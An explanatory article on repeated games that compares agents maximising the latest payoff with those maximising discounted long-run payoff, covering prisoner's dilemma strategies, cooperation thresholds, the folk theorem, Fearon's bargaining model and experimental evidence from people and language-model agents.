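# Most recent payoff versus long-run payoff as an agent's objective in repeated interaction

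## What it means to optimise for the latest payoff or for the long run

In a repeated interaction, the same parties deal with one another many times, and what one does today can change how the others behave tomorrow. Two petrol stations on the same street are a common textbook example. Either station can take most of the other's customers for a day by cutting its price a little, but the rival may respond with a cut of its own, and both then earn less for as long as the low prices last. Whether the first cut was a good move depends on whether the station's owner wanted to maximise that day's takings or the takings over all the years in which the two stations compete.

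Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has precise terms for such cases. Its "players" or "agents" can be people, animals, firms or computer programs.

### Stage games, histories and strategies

A stage game is a single round in which each player chooses an action and receives a numerical payoff. A repeated game is the same stage game played again and again. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, defines the history at any date as the list of all actions the players have taken up to then. A strategy is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history.

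A strategy is therefore a complete plan, which can be very long when written out in full. If two players have two actions each, every round can end in four ways, and a player in a ten-round game could face any of 349,525 histories. But the strategies researchers study most take only a sentence to describe.

The best-known stage game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the usual numbers, the player choosing the row receives:

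| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the partner does. It earns 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 per round, which is still less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

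Biologists often use a simpler version, the donation game. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2023), a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. A player then gets b − c if both cooperate, −c for cooperating alone, b for defecting alone and 0 if both defect. Defecting therefore always gains a player exactly c. But in the table above, it gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. This difference affects the best long-run play.

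The two simplest strategies, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the history. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. This strategy won the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Generous tit-for-tat reduces the damage by forgiving a defection with probability q.

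Grim trigger is much harsher, because the player cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for ever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) credit James Friedman with strategies of this type, in which any deviation returns the players to the one-shot equilibrium for good. A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats the last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. The player therefore cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported the strategy's unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

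### Ten rounds against tit-for-tat

Suppose a player faces a tit-for-tat partner for exactly ten rounds. Four plans give the following totals.

| Plan | Payoffs, round by round | Player's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 in every round | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5, then 1 nine times | 14 | 9 |
| Alternate, starting with a defection | 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on | 25 | 25 |
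| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 3 nine times, then 5 | 32 | 27 |

A player who looks only at the current round defects all ten times, because defecting gives a higher payoff in each round taken alone. The player's total is 14, less than half of what steady cooperation earns. From the second round on, this player chooses between 1 and 0, while a player who has kept cooperating chooses between 5 and 3. The defector outscores the partner 14 to 9, but outscoring the partner is a different aim from earning as much as possible.

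No plan earns more than 32, as working backwards shows. No round follows the tenth, so defecting there adds 2 with no later loss. Defecting in the ninth round also adds 2, but the partner then defects in the tenth, and the best payoff available there falls from 5 to 1. In any earlier round the gain is again 2 but the later loss is 3, because the player must at some point accept a 0 instead of a 3 to bring the partner back to cooperation. All this assumes that the partner plays tit-for-tat until the end, but a partner who also knows which round is last may defect in it.

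The result also depends heavily on who the partner is. Over ten rounds, the two constant plans earn the following:

| Partner's strategy | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 30 | 26 on average |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 30 | 30 |

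The stage game is the same in every row, and only the partner's responses differ. Win-stay, lose-shift does surprisingly little to deter a constant defector, because its user goes back to cooperating after each round of mutual defection and the defector's payoff alternates between 5 and 1.

### The two objectives

A myopic objective counts the payoff of the current round and nothing else. A far-sighted objective also counts later payoffs, usually with less weight the later they come. If r₀ is the payoff now, r₁ the payoff one round later, and so on, the far-sighted objective is the discounted sum

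r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. At γ = 0, only the current payoff r₀ counts, so the objective is myopic. At γ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

Sources differ slightly in how they total payoffs. For games of fixed length, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* adds them up, as the ten-round tables above do. Manea multiplies the discounted sum by one minus the discount factor, which puts it on the same scale as a single round's payoff and leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged. Differences in notation cause more trouble. Economists usually write δ for the discount factor, while researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of algorithms by trial and reward) write γ. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision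 Process?*, calls this clash the most frequent source of confusion between the two literatures. Glynatsi and colleagues use δ for the continuation probability, which is the chance that another round follows the current one. The arithmetic is closely related, because a payoff that arrives only with probability δ is worth, on average, δ times its size. The influence of later rounds on the present choice is called the "shadow of the future", whether those rounds count because the player is patient or because they are likely to happen.

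In reinforcement learning, the payoff is called the reward, and the strategy that an algorithm learns is called its policy.

### When the objectives disagree

The long-run value of an action has two parts:

value of action = immediate payoff + γ × value of what follows

"What follows" is the discounted total payoff from the next round on, assuming the agent plays as well as it can from there. If the partner's moves are uncertain, both parts are averages over the moves the partner might make.

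Now compare two actions, A and B, where A pays more in the current round. Write r(A) and r(B) for the immediate payoffs, and V(A) and V(B) for the values of what follows each. A myopic agent takes A. A far-sighted agent should take B exactly when r(B) + γV(B) is greater than r(A) + γV(A), which rearranges to

γ × [V(B) − V(A)] > r(A) − r(B)

The right side is the immediate gain from A, and the left side is the discounted loss that A causes later. The objectives therefore disagree only if A changes what follows and the discounted loss is larger than the gain. An action can substantially reduce later payoffs and still be the best choice in the long run. With more than two actions, the objectives disagree if this condition holds for at least one alternative to A.

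Garrido-Merchán analyses an indefinitely long game with a tit-for-tat partner. The partner copies the agent's last move, and nothing else about the partner matters, so the problem has only two situations. At γ = 0.6, the best play is worth 7.8125 when the partner is about to cooperate and 4.6875 when the partner is about to defect. The difference is 3.125, or 1.875 after one round of discounting.

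If the partner is about to cooperate, defecting gains 2 now, which is more than the discounted loss of 1.875, so both objectives favour defection. If the partner is about to defect, defecting gains only 1, so the objectives disagree, and the far-sighted agent does better to accept a payoff of 0 and restore the partner's cooperation. The far-sighted agent therefore alternates. At γ = 0.8 the two values are 15 and 12, and the discounted loss of 2.4 exceeds the gain in both situations, so the agent always cooperates. In the donation game the agent has no such reason to alternate, because defecting saves the same c in both situations. The point at which the agent switches from one pattern to another depends on the payoffs and on how the partner punishes.

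In many situations, maximising the latest payoff and maximising the long-run payoff lead to the same choice. This happens in a game played once and in the last round of a game of known length, because no later rounds follow. That is why the best plan above ends with a defection. It also happens when the partner ignores what the agent does, for example by always defecting or by tossing a coin every round. V(A) and V(B) are then equal, so an agent can maximise the long-run total by maximising each round separately, however patient it is. Garrido-Merchán notes that a repeated game with only one player reduces to choosing the action with the highest stage payoff in every round.

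The objectives can also agree when the partner responds to the agent's moves. Suppose the partner uses win-stay, lose-shift and is about to defect. If the agent defects too, it gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and because the two moves match, the partner cooperates in the next round. Defecting is better both immediately and in the long run, so a myopic agent plays that round correctly.

### Four kinds of short-sightedness

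The discount factor captures only one way in which an agent can be short-sighted. There are at least four, and an agent may have any of them without the others:

- It can ignore later rounds, so that only the current payoff enters its objective.
- It can judge a strategy by its last result, keeping or replacing a whole plan on the strength of the most recent payoff even though the plan was meant for many rounds.
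- It can treat others' moves as fixed, and compare its own actions as if the others would have played exactly the same way whatever it had done.
- It can ignore that others learn, allowing for how a partner's present strategy responds to its moves but not for how the partner will revise that strategy afterwards.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) notes that the usual reinforcement learning methods for training language models treat each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward. These methods therefore ignore how a response affects later rounds of the conversation.

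Judging a strategy by its last result reflects limited memory more than impatience. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that many models of how cooperation evolves treat memory inconsistently. Players remember only the previous round when they choose a move, yet they know the exact average payoff of every strategy when they decide whom to imitate. Glynatsi and colleagues instead model learners who compare only the payoffs from the last round. Such a learner may drop tit-for-tat after one bad result, even though that strategy makes sense only over many rounds.

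Measures of performance often assume that others' moves are fixed. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) criticises external regret, a standard measure for learning algorithms, for leaving out how opponents would have responded to different play.

An agent can count the payoff from every round and still ignore that others learn, which makes the omission easy to miss. In one experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues, two copies of a small language model played the prisoner's dilemma in games of twenty rounds. Although training adjusted each copy to raise its total over the whole game, each treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, and they settled into mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1.

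Researchers use the word "myopic" for several of these things. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) applies it to learners whose payoffs come from repeated play against a whole population, but who do not anticipate that the others are learning too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents as trained "myopically" when their training ignores how their actions affect what others later learn. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, a training method from 2018, does consider the partner's learning, but only the immediate effect on the partner's next update. Garcia Segura and colleagues call that perspective myopic as well.

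## How much the future must count before cooperation pays

How much a player later loses by defecting on a cooperative partner depends on how the partner punishes it. Each form of punishment therefore has its own threshold, the lowest discount factor at which steady cooperation yields at least as high a payoff as any alternative.

### The threshold for grim trigger

Game theorists label the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma T (defecting on a cooperator, here 5), R (mutual cooperation, 3), P (mutual defection, 1) and S (cooperating with a defector, 0).

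Suppose that both players use grim trigger and that the game has no last round. If both keep cooperating, each gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 at once. The partner then defects for ever, and the best the player can do from then on is to defect as well, for 1 in every round. Defecting is therefore worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), and cooperating is at least as good when

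3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. In letters, the condition is

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Garrido-Merchán works out the two totals around the threshold:

| Discount factor | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 |

An agent that defects gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round. At γ = 1/2, the weights of the later rounds (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1, which is the weight of the current round, so the gain and the loss cancel.

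Permanent defection is the harshest threat in this game, because a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting. So when γ is below 1/2, no two strategies that are best replies to each other can keep both players cooperating in every round. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

### The higher threshold for tit-for-tat

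A tit-for-tat partner stops punishing as soon as the player cooperates again, which opens up another way to profit. The player can defect, accept a 0 in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then defect again on a partner who has gone back to cooperating. This alternation brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − γ²). It beats steady cooperation when

5/(1 − γ²) > 3/(1 − γ)

Because 1 − γ² equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ), this simplifies to 5 > 3(1 + γ), which holds when γ is below 2/3. To deter alternation, the discount factor must satisfy

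γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3

The formula compares only two rounds. The player gains T − R = 2 now and gives up R − S = 3 in the next.

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Worth at γ = 0.6 | Worth at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.50 | 15.00 |
| Always defect | 6.50 | 9.00 |
| Alternate, starting with a defection | 7.81 | 13.89 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.6, permanent defection no longer yields more than continued cooperation, so two grim-trigger players could cooperate indefinitely. Either of two tit-for-tat players would still do better by switching to alternation.

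Another weakness of tit-for-tat is that patient players have a reason not to punish. A player who retaliates against a partner's accidental defection sets off the alternating defections described earlier and gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while a player who overlooks the mistake gets 3 in every round. Overlooking it gives a higher total whenever γ is above 2/3. This is the same threshold above which the threat of retaliation deters defection, so players patient enough to be deterred would also rather not retaliate.

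Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply after every possible history, including histories that should never occur. A pair of grim-trigger strategies meets this requirement when γ is at least 1/2. With the standard payoffs, a pair of tit-for-tat strategies never meets it. A player is both deterred from defecting and willing to retaliate only when γ is exactly 2/3, and even then the strategy fails after a round of mutual defection. Tit-for-tat would then have both players defect for ever, for a discounted total of 3 each, while a player who cooperated once would get 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, for a total of 6.

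### The best reply to tit-for-tat as a two-state problem

The three plans compared so far may not include the best one. Garrido-Merchán finds the best of all plans by treating the game as a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning in which the current state contains everything that matters for what follows. Here the state is whether the partner is about to cooperate (state C) or defect (state D).

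Write V(C) and V(D) for the values of the best play in these two states. At γ = 0.6,

V(C) = the larger of 3 + 0.6 × V(C) and 5 + 0.6 × V(D)

V(D) = the larger of 0 + 0.6 × V(C) and 1 + 0.6 × V(D)

In each line, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. One way to solve the equations is to guess the best choices and check them. If the player defects in state C and cooperates in state D, then V(C) = 5 + 0.6 × V(D) and V(D) = 0.6 × V(C). Substituting gives the values reported earlier, V(C) = 5/(1 − 0.36) = 7.8125 and V(D) = 4.6875. Cooperating in state C instead would give 3 + 0.6 × 7.8125 = 7.6875, less than 7.8125, and defecting in state D would give 1 + 0.6 × 4.6875 = 3.8125, less than 4.6875. The guess is therefore right, and no plan of any kind beats alternating between defection and cooperation.

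A computer can reach the same answer without guessing by using value iteration. It finds the best choices and their values when only one round counts, uses those values to find the best choices when two rounds count, and keeps adding rounds until the values settle.

| Rounds that count | Partner about to cooperate | Partner about to defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 (defect) | 1.00 (defect) |
| 2 | 6.00 (cooperate) | 3.00 (cooperate) |
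| 3 | 6.80 (defect) | 3.60 (cooperate) |
| 4 | 7.16 (defect) | 4.08 (cooperate) |
| No limit | 7.81 (defect) | 4.69 (cooperate) |

The top row shows the myopic agent's choices. Both change if the agent counts even one extra round, and with two rounds left the best plan is to cooperate now and defect at the end.

The same method works for any discount factor. When the partner is about to defect, cooperating lowers the current payoff by 1 and raises the next one from 1 to 5, so it is the better choice once 4γ exceeds 1. Against tit-for-tat, the best play is to always defect when γ is below 1/4, to alternate when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always cooperate when it is above 2/3. These results depend on the partner following a fixed rule. If the partner learns during the game, the last move no longer determines what the partner will do.

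### Why the thresholds coincide in the donation game

In the donation game, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, is then c, while T − P and R − S both equal b. The grim-trigger and tit-for-tat thresholds are therefore both c/b. Winning back a partner who is about to defect also becomes worthwhile at c/b, so there is no range in which alternation is best.

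A player gives up c now so that the partner will provide b in the next round. This is worthwhile when γb is at least c, which gives the common threshold. If a player gives up 1 to help and the partner gains 3, each player must value the next round at least a third as much as the current one.

The two thresholds differ in the standard game because the gain from defecting depends on the partner's move. Raising R from 3 to 4 makes that gain 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects, and both thresholds fall to 1/4. A threshold calculated for the donation game may not hold in other prisoner's dilemmas.

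### Patience and the chance of another round

Every threshold above also applies, with δ in place of γ, if the players do not discount but the game continues after each round only with probability δ. The expected total is then r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, which has the same form as the discounted sum. If players discount and the game may also end, each later round has weight γδ relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.7, the product is 0.63, which is high enough to sustain cooperation under grim trigger but not under tit-for-tat.

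García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the expected number of rounds as 1/(1 − δ), so the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 correspond to games that last two and three rounds on average. Actual lengths vary considerably, and at δ = 1/2, half of all games end after the first round.

Although the sums look alike, the discount factor describes a player's preferences, while the continuation probability describes the relationship. Two partners face the same chance of meeting again, but one may be much more impatient than the other. Anyone who wants to encourage cooperation can try to make further meetings more likely, for instance with a longer contract, without changing anyone's preferences.

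A random ending also adds risk, because the player doesn't know how many rounds there will be, whereas with pure discounting every round is certain to happen. *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games* compares ways of paying participants in experiments where the game ends at random. Paying for all rounds leads people to maximise the discounted sum if they maximise expected utility and are risk-neutral. Paying for only the last round does so whatever their attitude to risk. A given round is the last with probability (1 − δ) times a power of δ, so the chance of being paid for a round shrinks by a factor of δ each round, as a discount weight does.

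A player who receives only the most recent payoff can therefore still have good reason to be far-sighted, provided that nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. Paying for one completed round drawn at random shifts choices towards the present, because round one is in every draw and later rounds are in only some. At δ = 1/2, the second round then carries about 28% of the weight of the first, compared with 50% under discounting. Experimenters can also separate the expected length of the game from the discount factor. *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2025) compares the usual random ending with three methods that do this.

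### When both players know the last round

If both players know how many rounds there will be, they defect in every round. They defect in the last round because no retaliation can follow. In the round before it, each player knows that the partner will defect next time whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

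Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that players defect in every round in any Nash equilibrium, however many rounds the game has. Even players who do not discount future payoffs should defect in each of 100 rounds if they know the number, while players in a game that lasts 100 rounds on average (δ = 0.99) can cooperate throughout. This result is stronger than that of the ten-round calculation against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, where the best plan was to cooperate nine times because the partner did not reason about the ending.

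The argument needs several assumptions, and cooperation can return if one of them fails. The stage game must have only one equilibrium. If it has several, players can agree to finish with a good one as a reward or a bad one as a punishment, which gives them something to lose near the end. The players must also be able to count the rounds, because, as García and van Veelen point out, a player with too few internal states to recognise the last round cannot begin the induction. Finally, the number of rounds must be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a study of games whose length is not commonly known, even a very small departure from this condition can allow cooperation.

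### A small doubt about the partner

Kreps and colleagues drop a different assumption, that each player is certain the other reasons this way. In their game between two players, Row and Column, Row is very probably an ordinary player who wants the highest total, but Column believes there is a small probability, ε, that Row can play only tit-for-tat.

An ordinary Row now has a reputation to protect. A tit-for-tat player never defects on a partner who has just cooperated, so if Row does so even once, Column knows that Row is ordinary. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both players defect until the end. With the standard payoffs, such a defection earns Row at most 4 more than mutual defection would, and only once.

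The more rounds remain, the more Row gains by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat. Column can always choose to cooperate until Row first defects. With this strategy, Column earns 2 more per round than under mutual defection if Row is a tit-for-tat player, and loses at most 1 if Row is not. Column's expected gain must therefore be at least roughly 2ε for every remaining round, and a Row who imitates tit-for-tat earns nearly as much as Column does. Kreps and colleagues calculate that, with the standard payoffs, Row imitates tit-for-tat with certainty as long as more than 6/ε + 2 rounds remain.

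If ε is 1 in 100, the formula gives 602 rounds. The guarantee therefore covers little of a 700-round game, but all except the last 6% of a 10,000-round game. Kreps and colleagues also show that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε, not on the length of the game. Their limits are loose. In one example, where Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, the formula permits defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the final one.

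Cooperation can last until near the end even if Column knows that Row is ordinary, as long as Row is unsure whether Column knows. Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column gains by acting deceived.

Other kinds of doubt about the partner support cooperation less reliably. Suppose a player thinks the partner might enjoy returning cooperation enough to prefer it to defecting on a cooperator, even in a single round. Kreps and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if both have this doubt about each other. The same game also has equilibria without lasting cooperation. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

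### The folk theorem

Thresholds such as 1/2 and 2/3 show when two particular strategies can support cooperation. The folk theorem covers all strategies at once. It is so named because game theorists knew an early version before anyone had published it.

The theorem uses the minmax value, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the standard prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because the partner's most harmful move is to defect and the player's best response is to defect too. The theorem also uses the feasible payoffs, which are the averages that players can reach by mixing the outcomes of the stage game over time.

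*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) covers two players who repeat a game forever and can see all past actions. It proves that, for any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the minmax value, some subgame perfect equilibrium produces exactly that pair if the discount factor is close enough to 1. The exact result assumes that the players can coordinate on a public random signal, such as a coin toss. Without one, they can still get as close to those payoffs as they like.

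In the proof, the players follow an agreed pattern of play. If either deviates, both switch for a fixed number of rounds to actions that hold down the other's payoff, then return to the pattern. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it, so each player does better by completing it. This temporary punishment is unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma, because permanent mutual defection is already an equilibrium and holds both players to the minmax value.

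With three or more players, the theorem needs the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. Fudenberg and Maskin show why with a game in which three players choose between two options and each gets 1 if all three match, or 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, but then they also get 0. Since all three payoffs are always equal, the group cannot punish one member alone or reward only the others for punishing. No equilibrium of this game has an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. When the payoffs have enough dimensions, players can compensate punishers with slightly higher payoffs afterwards.

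### Patience does not select cooperation

The folk theorem allows outcomes other than mutual cooperation in every round. Constant mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor, and many unequal arrangements also become possible. Suppose that player A defects in every third round while player B cooperates, that both cooperate in the other rounds, and that any departure leads to permanent defection. A averages 3.67 per round and B averages 2. At γ = 0.8 neither gains by departing, although B would prefer equal treatment.

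With the standard payoffs, and again under the threat of permanent defection, players can sustain taking turns exploiting each other when γ is at least 1/4, while steady mutual cooperation requires at least 1/2. In another prisoner's dilemma, Fudenberg and Maskin find that constant defection is the only equilibrium when γ is below 1/2, and that many other equilibria appear at exactly 1/2.

Garrido-Merchán calculates that with the standard payoffs, one player can average as much as 4.327 while the other gets 1.01. A report that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated game therefore gives very little information unless it specifies which equilibrium. The discount factor alone does not determine which one they reached.

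Fudenberg and Maskin show that in long games with a known end, different small doubts about the partner support different outcomes. By giving a very small probability to a suitable kind of "crazy" player, they can come close to any of the payoffs that the two-player folk theorem allows in the endless game. Kreps and colleagues obtained cooperation because their imagined player plays tit-for-tat.

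Evolution might offer a better way to choose among equilibria. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton showed that a population of tit-for-tat players can resist a few newcomers with a different strategy if and only if the continuation probability is at least as large as both thresholds derived above (2/3 with the standard payoffs). They also showed that a population of constant defectors can resist isolated newcomers at any continuation probability, but not necessarily a cluster of them. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat players do better than the surrounding defectors once about 5% of their interactions are with one another.

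García and van Veelen dispute how stable this is. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do exactly as well as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance until defectors can invade. At δ = 0.9, a defector can expect 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against a tit-for-tat player, while unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players get 30 with each other or their own kind. A defector therefore does better than either once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44% of the population.

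García and van Veelen find that if any strategy is allowed, populations can leave every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a similar way, including the uncooperative ones. They expect populations to move back and forth between cooperation and defection, and the supply of new strategies to matter more than how sophisticated the players are. This is compatible with Axelrod and Hamilton's condition, which rules out direct invasion by a strategy that earns more, because García and van Veelen also consider new strategies that earn the same and make it possible for others to invade.

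### How a longer future can delay agreement

In all these models the players can start cooperating at once. Real negotiators usually have to agree on terms first, and Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that agreement can be harder to reach when they give future payoffs more weight.

Fearon models two states choosing between two deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. In the bargaining phase, each state holds out for its favourite until one gives in, and both suffer from the lack of cooperation in the meantime. In the enforcement phase, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, and each punishes cheating by defecting permanently.

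Time runs continuously in the model, and states discount future payoffs at a rate r (a low r means patience). In the enforcement phase, a state can cheat for a period Δ before the other side detects it. The weight on payoffs after detection is e^(−rΔ), which acts as the discount factor, and Fearon's condition for an enforceable deal is the grim-trigger threshold in different notation. Faster monitoring therefore has the same effect as greater patience. If neither deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to bargain seriously.

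Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. Let d be the difference in value per year between a state's better and worse deal. Winning the contest is then worth d/r in total, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. Waiting also matters less to a patient state. In the equilibria with delay, each state is always indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. If the prize is larger, this balance requires a lower chance that the rival is about to give in, so both hold out longer. The expected delay is

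d / (r × [1 + k₁ + k₂ − d])

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' yearly costs of not cooperating and 1 is the total yearly benefit that a deal divides between them. In Fearon's numerical example, d = 1, both costs are 5 and r is 10% a year. The expected delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. If r were 1%, the same formula would give an expected delay of ten years and a chance of about 10% of agreement within the first.

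The result still holds if the future is finite or if the states have incomplete knowledge of each other. If the gains from cooperation will disappear at some date, states settle sooner the closer that date is. If each state knows only its own losses from going without a deal, the expected delay is still about 1/r. States with small losses hold out longest, and by waiting they show the other side how strong their position is.

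The restriction to two deals matters more. With a range of compromises and full information, standard bargaining models lead to immediate agreement whatever the discount rate. With private information, some equilibria have the delays that Fearon describes, while in others agreement becomes immediate as waiting becomes less harmful. Even the two-deal model has equilibria in which one side gives in at once, so Fearon predicts damaging standoffs only in some cases.

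In the equilibria behind the delay formula, patient states wait longer for a deal than impatient ones but, by their own valuation, lose no larger a share of the future. The expected wait is proportional to 1/r, but patient states also give weight to a correspondingly longer future. In the numerical example, the time without a deal takes up about 9% of the discounted future whether r is 10% or 1%. The longer wait still harms anyone who needs the agreement by a particular date.

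Fearon offers only a preliminary assessment of the evidence. Case studies of negotiations over trade, finance and arms often find that disputes over terms caused more difficulty than fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the economic negotiations at the Bonn summit of 1978. These findings fit the model but support it only weakly, because states that expect cheating may never open serious negotiations, and studies of negotiations would miss those cases. Fearon also acknowledges that technical complexity and the search for domestic support can slow talks, however long the states expect a deal to last.

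## Whether people, animals and language models respond to the shadow of the future

To test whether players respond to the shadow of the future as the theory predicts, experimenters vary the chance of another round and tell the players what it is.

### Random endings and fixed lengths

The first experiments of this kind gave mixed results. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan measured how often people cooperated in the first round at three continuation probabilities:

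| Year of publication | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| 1983 | 18% | 37% | 29% |

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, points out weaknesses in both experiments. Participants were in fact playing against the experimenter, who used tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and their pay was not proportional to their points. Because one person's gain was another's loss, participants had a reason to outscore the others instead of earning as many points as they could.

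The basic design also doesn't separate the effect of the shadow of the future from that of game length. Raising the continuation probability makes games longer on average, and people might cooperate more in longer games even when they know which round is last. Dal Bó therefore ran two kinds of session. In one, a public random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. The continuation probability was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and players knew the length in advance. Dal Bó paired players so that no two met in more than one game and nobody's choices could affect, even indirectly, how their later partners behaved.

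People cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot games and 38% at δ = 3/4. In the last round of the fixed-length games, they cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. They also cooperated less in the first round of fixed-length games than in the first round of random-length games with the same average length, so the known ending affected their choices from the start. In another experiment, by John Duffy and Jack Ochs and cited by Dal Bó, people cooperated 55% of the time when they kept the same partner at δ = 0.9, but only 6% when they changed partners after every round.

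Dal Bó also used two payoff tables to see whether people respond to the threshold for grim trigger:

| | T | R | P | S | Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Second game | 100 | 75 | 45 | 10 | 0.45 |

At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second game. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of outcomes in that game and in less than 3% in the first, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. Even so, players in the second game failed to reach mutual cooperation in four out of five outcomes, although they could have sustained it. Dal Bó also displayed a new random number every ten seconds, in case players wanted the public signal that the folk theorem assumes, but they ignored it.

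### Experience and doubt about the partner

People often need practice before the continuation probability has much effect on how they play. In Dal Bó's fixed-length games, they started with cooperation rates above 20% and learned to defect, while in some of the random-length games they learned to cooperate.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, examined this with the pooled data of many experiments. The 2016 version of their survey covers 15 papers, 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. From these data Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with the payoffs of Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment, depending on how many repeated games they had played:

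| Repeated game | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7th | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15th | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In the first game, moving from the lowest to the highest continuation probability raises cooperation by only about 13 percentage points, close to the 17 points Roth and Murnighan found. By the fifteenth game, the difference is 61 points. Roth and Murnighan's participants played just one repeated game at each probability, which probably explains much of why the effect they found was weak.

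These figures are a statistical model's predictions for first-round choices only. Papers by one or both of the survey's authors supplied 73% of the participants, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

The middle column hardly changes with experience. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, yet only about half of experienced players cooperate at δ = 0.5. This seems to be because players are unsure what their partner will do. A player using grim trigger does well against another grim-trigger player, but gets the lowest payoff in the first round against a partner who always defects.

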